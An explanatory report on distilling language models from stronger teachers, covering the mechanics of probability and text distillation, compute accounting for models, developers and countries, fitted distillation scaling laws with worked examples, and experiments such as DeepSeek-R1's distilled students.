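# Distillation from stronger AI models and why a developer's own compute predicts its models' capability less well

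## How distillation works and whose compute gets counted

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers have used it for more than a decade, mostly to transfer the ability of a large, expensive model to a small one that is cheap to run. Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, calls it a widely used and legitimate technique and says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. Developers can also distil a competitor's model if they can get access to it.

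A distilled student gains ability from the computing power, or compute, that the teacher's developer used to train the teacher. Forecasters and lawmakers treat the compute behind a model as a rough guide to what the model can do. If they count only the compute that went into the student, they will underestimate what it can do.

### What the student receives

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software running it draws one token according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. In distillation, another model, called the teacher, supplies the target that the model is trained to match. The teacher can do this in several ways, which differ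 a good deal in how much they reveal about the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model is working out the price of 12 pens sold at three for £2. When it is about to write the price, it gives a probability of 90% to 8, which is correct, 6% to 24, 3% to 18 and 1% to 6. (These probabilities are invented, and each number counts as one token.) Each wrong answer comes from a recognisable mistake. Charging £2 for every pen gives 24, inverting the ratio gives 18, and halving 12 gives 6.

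In probability distillation, the student receives all four percentages and trains until its own come close to them. It learns the answer and also that 24 is a more likely mistake than 6. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave the method its name, uses the example of an image classifier that rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck but is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The ratios among the wrong answers' probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned about which things resemble each other.

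The trouble is that a good teacher is often very confident, and tiny probabilities have hardly any effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them. A network computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each option i, and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution. At T = 2 the pen teacher's 90, 6, 3 and 1% become roughly 65, 17, 12 and 7%. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use. When the trainers also know the correct answers, they can combine two terms:

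L = (1 − λ) · H(correct answer, student at 1) + λ · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T)

Here H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p, and λ sets the weight on the teacher's predictions. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight on the teacher. The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the training signal by about that factor.

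They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In a variant, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave that digit on images of other digits.

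With language models, developers apply the same loss at each token position. The softening seems to matter less there. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best students at T = 1. Developers still need the teacher's probabilities, which normally requires having its weights (its parameters) or its owner's cooperation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that with a proprietary teacher such as GPT-5, an outsider gets only the text.

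Training on that text is output distillation. In its simplest form, the developer trains the student to predict the teacher's answers as though people had written them. For the pen question, the student receives one sampled answer. It is 8 nine times in ten, and when it is 24, nothing marks it as an error. A single sample also doesn't show the other possible answers. It takes 100 samples on average to see the 1% answer once, and more than 500 to measure the 6% answer's probability to within about a percentage point. With a real vocabulary, the text leaves out even more. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) chose among 50,257 tokens at every step, so a full distribution contains 50,257 numbers, while the text contains one token.

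Still, both forms train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of those probabilities. A student with only text needs more of it than a student that also sees the probabilities.

The student can learn more from each question if the teacher's answer includes its reasoning. A reasoning trace for the pens question might read, "12 pens make four groups of three, each group costs £2, and four times two is eight." The student then trains on a couple of dozen tokens instead of one, and those tokens show a procedure that also works for 15 or 30 pens. This is still output distillation, since the trace is text. If a provider doesn't show the original trace, a customer can ask the model to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic reports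 catching prompts that did this at scale.

All of these forms share a weakness, because the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. When the student works alone and makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a context its training did not cover, and errors accumulate. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reviews a large body of work on the remedy, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher gives feedback on them.

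The remedy fits naturally into reinforcement learning (RL), where a model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. Suppose the student answers the pen problem by multiplying 12 by £2 to get £24. An automatic checker would give this a zero, and the student would learn that something was wrong but not what. A teacher whose probabilities are available can score each token by how likely it would have been to write that token. In a worked example from Thinking Machines, the tokens that began the wrong line of thought were penalized, but the wrong final answer was not, because it followed predictably from what came before. In the pen problem, the teacher would likewise penalize the decision to multiply 12 by £2 but not the resulting 24.

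A teacher that returns only text can also grade the student's attempts. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compare four of its own answers to each problem with eight attempts by a small student. GPT-5.2 then wrote a list of weighted criteria and checked every attempt against it. The reward is the share of the total weight that an attempt earns. For the pens, the criteria might be grouping them in threes (weight 5), multiplying correctly (2) and stating a price (1). The £24 answer earns 3/8, or about 0.38. An attempt that finds four groups but gets the multiplication wrong earns 6/8, because it gets credit for the most important step.

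Hong and colleagues found that the criteria identified correct reasoning better than the teacher's probabilities did, even though the probabilities hold much more information. Using a pool of attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, they measured, in effect, how often each signal ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one. The criteria did so about 90% of the time and the probabilities 35%, where chance would give 50%. The apparent reason is that the teacher assigned higher probabilities to fluent reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. The result comes from contest mathematics and a student with 4 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to tasks where right and wrong are harder to tell apart. But it does suggest that a provider who withholds probabilities is withholding less useful information than the count of numbers implies.

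### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. For most language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set out the reasoning, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, gives the same derivation. Running a model forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it costs about 2 × N × D, where D is now the number of tokens the model processes. Both rules ignore some extra work on very long inputs, and for models that switch on only part of their parameters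 for each token, N is the part in use.

The rules show how lopsided distillation is. Take an invented teacher with 400 billion parameters and a student with 30 billion:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Pretrain the student on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher writes 10 billion tokens of traces | 2 × 400 billion × 10 billion | 8 × 10²¹ |
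| Student trains on those traces | 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ |

Generating the teacher's answers and training the student on them together take about half a percent as much compute as the student's pretraining (its first and largest training stage, on general text). Training the teacher took twenty times as much compute as that pretraining. In a real case, Thinking Machines estimated that generating 400,000 worked answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training an 8-billion-parameter student on them took 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

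Forecasters care about these totals because capability has tended to rise with them. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. On a hard mathematics test, the rise was about 17 points, but scores were much more scattered around the trend.

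Regulators also have practical reasons to use compute as a measure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites Heim and Koessler's argument that compute tracks capability and risk, and that officials can measure it early in a model's life and outsiders can verify it. Compute also depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares to uranium enrichment as a point of control. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

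### Three ledgers

Compute is commonly totaled by model, by developer or by country. Whether these totals include the compute used to train the teacher depends on where the teacher came from.

| Ledger | Teacher from the same company | Teacher from a rival at home | Teacher from a rival abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student model's | missing | missing | missing |
| Its developer's | present | missing | missing |
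| Its country's | present | present | missing |

The compute attributed to a model usually includes little beyond its own training. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, an essay by the research institute Epoch AI, observes that policies typically count the student's training run and ignore the teacher's. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pretraining and later training stages but not the generation of synthetic data.

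European rules go a little further. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers checking whether they have reached the AI Act's threshold should count the compute used to generate any non-public synthetic data, including samples they discarded. They need not count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. In the invented example, the developer would count the 8 × 10²¹ FLOP used to generate the text but not the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher. If the developer had started from the teacher's weights instead of its text, the Commission would want that training compute included. New York's legislature originally tried to cover distilled models directly. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, its first text covered models made by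 using a larger model "or the output therefrom" to train a smaller one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment dropped that provision.

A developer's total compute includes everything the company does with its chips, which is far more than training the models it sells. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only roughly a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. When a company distils from its own teacher model, the total includes the compute used to train the teacher. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth, so the smaller models look surprisingly good for the compute used to train them, but not for Meta's total compute. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Chinese company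 DeepSeek, whose reported cost of under $6 million for its V3 model left out the cost of R1, the in-house model that had taught it.

When the teacher belongs to a rival, the student developer's own records also fail to capture the teacher's compute. At most, they show what the developer paid to query the teacher through the rival's API. Casper and colleagues note that a customer often cannot know how much compute its queries used and would have to estimate it from market prices. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the compute used to generate the answers, not the compute used to train the teacher.

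Denain lists Microsoft's phi-4 among the newer models that beat older ones trained with equal compute, and takes this as a sign of algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. Better methods surely explain some of the improvement. But phi-4 also learned from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data cost about a quarter of its pretraining budget. The compute that trained GPT-4o counts toward OpenAI's total, so a comparison at equal compute attributes whatever GPT-4o contributed to Microsoft's methods.

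When a company distils another company's model, its country's compute total still includes the compute used to train the teacher if both companies are in the same country. The total misses that compute if the teacher's developer is abroad, as US companies say is the case for several Chinese developers. In Epoch AI's *China compute trends*, a model counts as Chinese if at least one of the organisations that developed it has its headquarters in China, and the compute assigned to it is the model's own. Counting chips by location would not help, because the American teacher trained on chips outside China. The omission matters because of the gap between the two countries' hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. An analyst who sees strong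 models come out of much smaller data centres could conclude that compute matters less than it did, when part of the compute behind those models was counted under the teacher's developer.

The compute multiplier measures how much a student gains from its teacher. It is the compute the student would have needed to reach the same capability without the teacher, divided by the compute its own developer used. If the invented student, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, performs like a model trained without a teacher on 5.4 × 10²⁴, its multiplier is three, however much compute went into the teacher. Adding the teacher's whole training compute to every student's would be wrong, because the teacher also serves paying customers, may teach dozens of other models, and would have been trained anyway. This is also why distillation saves the student's developer so much compute. Busbridge and colleagues find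 that it can beat ordinary training when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

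## What scaling laws for distillation predict

How much compute a teacher saves depends on the student's size, how long the student trains and how good the teacher is. *Distillation Scaling Laws* is the most thorough attempt to quantify this. For the paper, Busbridge and colleagues at Apple distilled hundreds of students and fitted a scaling law to the results. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the performance of many fairly small models, then use to predict the results of new training runs.

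Scaling laws for distillation predict the student model's loss. To measure it, researchers give the model text it has not trained on, note the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2.30, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%, and at 2.20 about 11%. Even a reduction this small can take a lot of compute.

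### The fitted law

Busbridge and colleagues needed a baseline, so they first fitted a law for ordinary training, in which a model learns from real text without a teacher:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, but N here excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. A fit to 73 runs gave the estimates E = 1.220, A = 3355, B = 18186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452.

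For distillation, the researchers used teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and between a few billion and 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students trained only to match the teacher's full probabilities for the next token, with no weight on the actual next token. In one set of runs, the researchers fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and data within a given compute budget. In another, they fixed the student and varied the teacher's size and data in the same way. A third set covered as wide a range of teacher-student pairings as possible.

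The teacher's size and training data turned out to affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot of training were equally useful if their losses were equal. This let the researchers describe a teacher with a single number, and they fitted the following law to 697 runs:

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × K × (A′ / Nₛ^α′ + B′ / Dₛ^β′)^γ′

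K = [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lₛ, Lₜ | Loss of the student and of the teacher | |
| L₀ | Loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens | |
| Nₛ, Dₛ | The student's parameters and the tokens it trains on | |
| A′, α′ | Effect of the student's size | 2243, 0.321 |
| B′, β′ | Effect of the student's tokens | 24181, 0.637 |
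| γ′ | Exponent on size and tokens together | 0.764 |
| c₀ | How fast the student falls behind as the teacher improves | 2.549 |
| d₁ | Value of Lₜ / L₀ around which K changes its behaviour | 1.315 |
| f₁ | How gradual that change is | 0.090 |
| c₁ | How steeply K falls for weaker teachers | 522.6 |

Everything after the first Lₜ is how far the student falls short of its teacher. K depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could have learned alone. K is close to zero when the teacher is weak by that standard, and the student ends up about as good as the teacher. If the teacher is strong, K is close to one, and the student falls further behind as the teacher improves.

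The law matches the observed losses to within about 1%, even when the researchers fitted it to weaker students and tested it on stronger ones. All the factors are positive, so the formula can't predict a student that beats its teacher. In the experiments, however, large students sometimes beat weak teachers, although further distillation eventually brought the students back to their teachers' level.

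### A worked example

Take a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens. Without a teacher, the law for ordinary training gives

L₀ = 1.220 + (0.714 + 0.661)^0.452 = 2.375

Now give it a teacher with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. By the same law, the teacher's loss is 2.00. The distillation law then gives

Lₛ = 2.00 + 0.171 × 0.718 × 2.257 = 2.277

A model of the student's size would need about 58.5 billion tokens of ordinary training to reach the same loss. Distillation therefore saves almost two-thirds of the student's training compute, which is a compute multiplier of about 2.9. A developer without a teacher could reach that loss with less compute by choosing a larger model, which lowers the multiplier to about 2.5. Both figures are approximate. If the predicted loss is off by 1%, the 2.9 could be anything from about 2 to 4.

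These multipliers leave out the teacher's compute. The table includes it, estimated with the rules of thumb from the previous section, and compares the 8-billion-parameter teacher with a smaller one that trained for longer.

| | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 2 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's loss | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| Student's loss | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| FLOP to train the student | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
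| FLOP to run the teacher | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.8 × 10²⁰ |
| FLOP to train the teacher | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10²¹ |
| FLOP for ordinary training to the same student loss | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |

Running the larger teacher over all 20 billion tokens takes more than twice as much compute as training the student. A developer that has to run this teacher itself would use 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, more than ordinary training would take. The smaller teacher is almost as good and takes much less compute to run, so distillation with it takes 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 3.0 × 10²⁰ for ordinary training. If the developer must also train the teacher, distillation with either one takes about twenty times as much compute as ordinary training.

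### Who pays for the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues compared ordinary training with distillation in four cases, where the student's compute budget included training the teacher, running it, both or neither. For each case, they searched for the best combination of teacher and data rather than using arbitrary teachers like those in the table above.

When the compute budget had to cover training the teacher, ordinary training produced a better model than distillation, or an equally good one at very large budgets. So a developer that has no teacher and wants only one model of a given size should train it directly.

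When the teacher already existed, or had enough other uses to justify training it, distillation produced better students than training without a teacher, up to a certain amount of compute. Beyond that amount, the two methods gave equally good students, because a student's size limits what it can learn with or without a teacher. Distillation only gets the student to that limit with less compute. Larger students need more compute to reach their limits, so distillation helps them up to a higher amount of compute.

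In the example, the benefit of the 8-billion-parameter teacher shrinks as the number of tokens grows, with the student's multiplier falling from 2.9 at 20 billion tokens to about 1.4 at 512 billion. The formulas put the crossover between 2 and 3 trillion tokens, well outside the range of the experiments. The two predicted losses are so close by then that the fit's 1% error could move the crossover a long way.

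The paper also reports that distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 took roughly three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and distilling one with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 took about half. Ordinary training would therefore need about 1.3 and 2 times as much compute, respectively, to reach the same loss. The paper presents these figures as applying when the budget covers both training and running the teacher, but that contradicts its main result, so they probably apply to a case where the teacher already exists.

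A developer that distils a rival's model doesn't have to train a teacher, which can make distillation a poor use of compute. If it buys the teacher's answers through an API, it spends compute only on training the student, but if it downloads an open-weight teacher, it also has to run that model.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

It would be natural to assume that a developer should always distil the strongest model it can get. In fact, students improve as their teachers improve, but only up to a point, after which they get worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The distillation law gives these losses for the student with 1 billion parameters:

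| Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 20 billion tokens | Student's loss after 512 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 | 2.16 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| 1.8 | 2.26 | 2.18 |
| 1.7 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.27 |

When the student trains on 20 billion tokens, the best teacher has a loss of about 1.7. At 512 billion tokens, the best teacher has a loss of about 2.0, and a teacher with a loss of 1.8 is slightly worse than no teacher. The law for ordinary training gives a loss of roughly 1.8 for a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. That model is about three times the size of the largest one in the study, so the lower rows are extrapolations. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get worse under better teachers in their actual training runs.

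One explanation for why a more capable teacher can produce a worse student has been proved in a simplified setting. Suppose that the target is a sum of many components, of which the teacher can represent the first *m* and the student the first *n*, and that each model has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. While *m* is smaller than *n*, a more capable teacher has more to pass on. Once *m* exceeds *n*, the teacher has to shrink the coefficients it shares with the student to make room for components that the student can't represent. The student copies the shrunken coefficients and gets worse. In this explanation, whether a more capable teacher helps depends on how much each model can learn, which depends on its training data as well as its size.

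Lu and Liu (2026) found much the same in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, a pretraining study that paired a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained longest, the one the same size as the student raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary training. The 3.8-billion-parameter teacher raised it by 3.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter teacher by 2.8%. Even a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher with less training than the student helped a little, as long as the student's training gave most of the weight to real text.

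Their figures also support the claim that the teacher's loss, rather than its size, determines how much the student improves, at least on text like the training data. Three teachers of very different sizes had almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss), between 10.0 and 10.3, and improved the student's perplexity by 3.0 to 3.3%. The gains were larger on text from other sources, reaching 8.9% with the best teacher. Busbridge and colleagues measured loss only on the kind of text their models had trained on, so their law may understate the benefit on other text.

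The capacity gap means that a rival's best model may not be the best teacher, especially for a small student. It also means that a student of fixed size won't keep improving as frontier models get stronger.

### From pretraining to text and reasoning

The law covers probability distillation during pretraining, whereas the cases that US companies complain about involve output distillation in post-training (the stages after pretraining). Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for distillation from text as well, but they say they can't be sure, and they name the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as an example of the method they did not test. Song and Zheng also restrict the law to pretraining in their survey.

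Loss may also be the wrong measure. It tracked the students' scores on simple English tests well, but most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A scaling law fitted to such models can hardly predict how much a teacher improves advanced reasoning or programming.

One experiment bears on what a student loses when a provider restricts the teacher's output. The researchers kept only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000, and the student's loss rose by 0.11, more than the teacher's whole benefit in the worked example. When they gave 30% of the weight to the real next token, the student's loss came within 0.01 of its loss with the full probabilities. Real text can therefore make up for a lot of missing information, although post-training often has no equivalent of the real next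 token.

More recent work has moved closer to post-training. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own attempts. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained the teachers with RL on mathematics problems, and fitted a law for the student's best accuracy, G:

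1 − G = 0.97 × Nₛ^(−0.30) × Nₜ^0.27 × (1 − Gₜ)^0.95

Gₜ is the teacher's accuracy, and Nₛ and Nₜ are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters. A teacher larger than the student counts as being the student's size, because on average larger teachers brought little further benefit. The smallest students did worse with larger teachers. For example, the 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

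This agrees with the capacity gap but not with the rest of Busbridge and colleagues' account. At equal accuracy, smaller teachers were better, so a teacher's accuracy didn't determine how useful it was. A partly trained 3-billion-parameter teacher with 66.0% accuracy brought a 7-billion-parameter student to 73.8%, while a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with 63.6% accuracy brought the same student to 77.5%. Students also beat every teacher smaller than themselves, which the pretraining law can't represent.

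A student distilled from a teacher of its own size scored within half a percentage point of what RL on the student itself achieved, and larger teachers brought no benefit. This suggests that distillation mostly saved the compute that RL on the student would have used, and did little to raise the best score the student could reach. Busbridge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pretraining. The RL evidence comes from one family of models and from problems with checkable answers, where RL works particularly well.

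Bao and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's text alone. The results were worse in every pairing they tried, by less than a point when the models were the same size and by 28.4 points when the smallest teacher taught the largest student. No teacher in these pairings was larger than its student, though the teacher usually is larger when a developer distils a frontier model.

Several smaller results suggest that the capacity gap in on-policy distillation depends partly on the method. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse with a teacher of 14 billion than with one of 4 billion, but it did better with the larger teacher when the researchers gave less weight to that teacher's unreliable feedback. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) reports that teachers of 4 and 14 billion parameters guided a student of 1.7 billion about equally well. *Towards Understanding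 On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. It reports that in some settings, distillation improved students' results when they were allowed a few attempts but worsened them when they were allowed many, so a score based on a single attempt can overstate what the student has gained.

The closest thing to a scaling study for text from a much stronger teacher is *Scale or Reason?* by Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025). They had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answer the same prompts with and without a reasoning trace, and trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one version or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a student with 3 billion parameters trained on traces scored 55.4%, ahead of one with 14 billion trained on plain answers. But the smallest students sometimes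 did worse with traces. After training on a mathematics dataset, the student with 0.5 billion parameters scored 9.2% with traces and 14.5% with plain answers. This closely resembles the capacity gap, except that the teacher is the same and only its answers are harder to learn from.

The traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain answers, so training on them took far more compute. For the same training compute, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did better than a smaller one trained on traces. Traces were competitive only on open-ended tasks with students of at least 7 billion parameters. These comparisons must count only the compute used for distillation, because in one of them a student with 7 billion parameters needed a fifth of the compute of one with 3 billion, which would be impossible if the total included pretraining. The study also included no students trained without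 a teacher, so it can't provide a compute multiplier.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) reports that the form of the teaching also mattered. The researchers, at NVIDIA, shrank a 32-billion-parameter model by removing parts of it, then used the original to retrain the smaller model to classify financial headlines. Training on labels alone did not restore the general knowledge lost in the shrinking, but training on a mixture of labels and reasoning traces recovered some of it. The task is narrow and the student was made from its teacher, so the result may be only weak evidence about distilling a rival's model.

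Text distillation differs most from the pretraining law in the amount of data it uses. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites earlier findings that as few as 1,000 good reasoning traces can greatly improve a student's mathematics, whereas Busbridge and colleagues trained their students on billions of tokens. With so little text, the distillation stage takes almost no compute, so the multiplier depends on how much RL or additional pretraining the student would have needed to learn the same thing without a teacher.

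## What controlled experiments show a student gains

In early 2023, several groups trained free models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that they were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such students more carefully and found that they had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT.

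The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers, much of it posted online by users. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the student did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% before training. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it used a list 83% of the time.

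But on tests of general knowledge, programming and factual recall, this broad training didn't improve the students' scores and sometimes lowered them. One student explained an RL method with the structure and confidence of ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily miss such errors.

The students did much better when the training data resembled the test. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained separate students on them.

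| Score on Natural Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 17 | 20 |
| After broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After questions like the test's | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a convenient measure for such results, the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes:

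(student's score after − student's score before) / (teacher's score − student's score before)

For the student with 13 billion parameters, the narrow data closed 64% of the gap, while the broad data widened it by 45%.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning (a short round of further training on chosen examples) mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Larger base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained, scored steadily better, while more ChatGPT data did not help. If this had remained true, distillation would barely have weakened the link between compute and capability, because a developer would still have had to pay for a better base model.

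### What reasoning traces changed

Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write up to thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Students trained on this reasoning can gain far more than the students of 2023 did, although the newer students also started from much better base models.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) separates the two causes by keeping the student the same. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters either on questions and final answers or on traces from one of three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 3% with answers alone and 52 to 55% with traces. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 11% with answers alone and 12 to 16% with traces. Before this training it scored about 1% on both tests, which is so low that it was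 probably failing to answer in the expected format, so part of the gain may come from learning that format. The small improvement on MATH suggests that traces help a student little when the problems are too hard for it.

DeepSeek ran the best-documented experiment with larger students and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company had made R1 by training its V3 base model with RL, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check. Partway through, researchers used the model to generate solutions to many problems and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. The dataset had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Mathematics and programming made up 92% of the tokens.

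DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models on this dataset, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family, going through the data two or three times. DeepSeek did not use RL on them afterwards. The students trained on text alone, although a note in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes them as having access to the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who could obtain R1's full traces could have trained students the same way.

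The table gives the percentage of problems that the Qwen students solved on their first attempt. For comparison, it also includes R1 and two models that don't write long traces. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
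| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Alibaba's own post-trained version of the 32-billion-parameter model, made without R1, scored 26.7% on AIME, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond, according to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). From that baseline, training on R1's text closed 86% of the gap to R1's own scores on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA Diamond.

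The students probably fell further behind on GPQA Diamond because it requires more knowledge. An intermediate model from DeepSeek's work on R1 supports this explanation. DeepSeek made it by training the 671-billion-parameter V3 base model on the same dataset as the students. This model beat the 32-billion-parameter student by only 1.1 points on MATH-500 but by 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. The dataset seems to have taught both models to reason at length, but it couldn't supply the knowledge that the larger model had gained in pretraining.

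### Distillation compared with direct RL

A developer without a teacher could instead train the student with RL. DeepSeek tried this on the same base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps:

| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| After distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

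Each step of the RL run used 512 attempts, for a total of more than 5 million. If these averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure), generating them and training on them took about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the student on R1's text took about a third of that compute and produced a better model.

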